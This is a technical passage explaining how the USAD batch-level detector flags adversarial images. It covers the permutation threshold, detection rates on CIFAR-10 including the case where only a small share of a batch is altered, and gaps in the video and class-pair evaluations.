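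To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly shuffles pictures between the batch and the reference set and recalculates the score. If the batch is clean, shuffling shouldn't change the score much. USAD flags the batch if its original score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled scores. This limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches, provided that clean batches come from the same distribution as the reference set.

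On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten altered pictures. An adaptive attack reduced the detection rate to 81.8%, but with 20 pictures per batch it rose to 99.8%. These figures can't be compared with the recall of an ordinary detector, because USAD doesn't identify which pictures are adversarial.

Every picture in those batches was altered. An attacker who sends only a few altered pictures among many clean ones is much harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a non-adaptive attack at 8/255 and a reference set of 100 pictures. The table shows how often USAD flagged the batch.

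| Share of batch that is adversarial | Batch of 50 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 11% |

With one altered picture in a batch of 50, USAD raised an alarm no more than 5% of the time, which is its limit for false alarms on clean batches. Zhou and colleagues show that detecting an adversarial share half as large requires roughly four times the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference pictures and m pictures in the batch. Larger batches help, but with 100 reference pictures, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective size only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100.

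USAD's results aren't broken down by class pair either. One experiment compared clean and altered video clips of the same activity, but it covered only two classes, applying eye make-up and archery, which came first in the dataset's alphabetical list. The average detection rate was 81.5% over 65 videos.

Testing class pairs with batches would also need a suitable reference set. A clean batch containing only dogs would probably have less varied activations than a reference set with all ten classes, so USAD might flag it even without an attack. For cat-to-dog attacks, a fairer test would compare altered cat pictures labelled "dog" with clean pictures labelled "dog".
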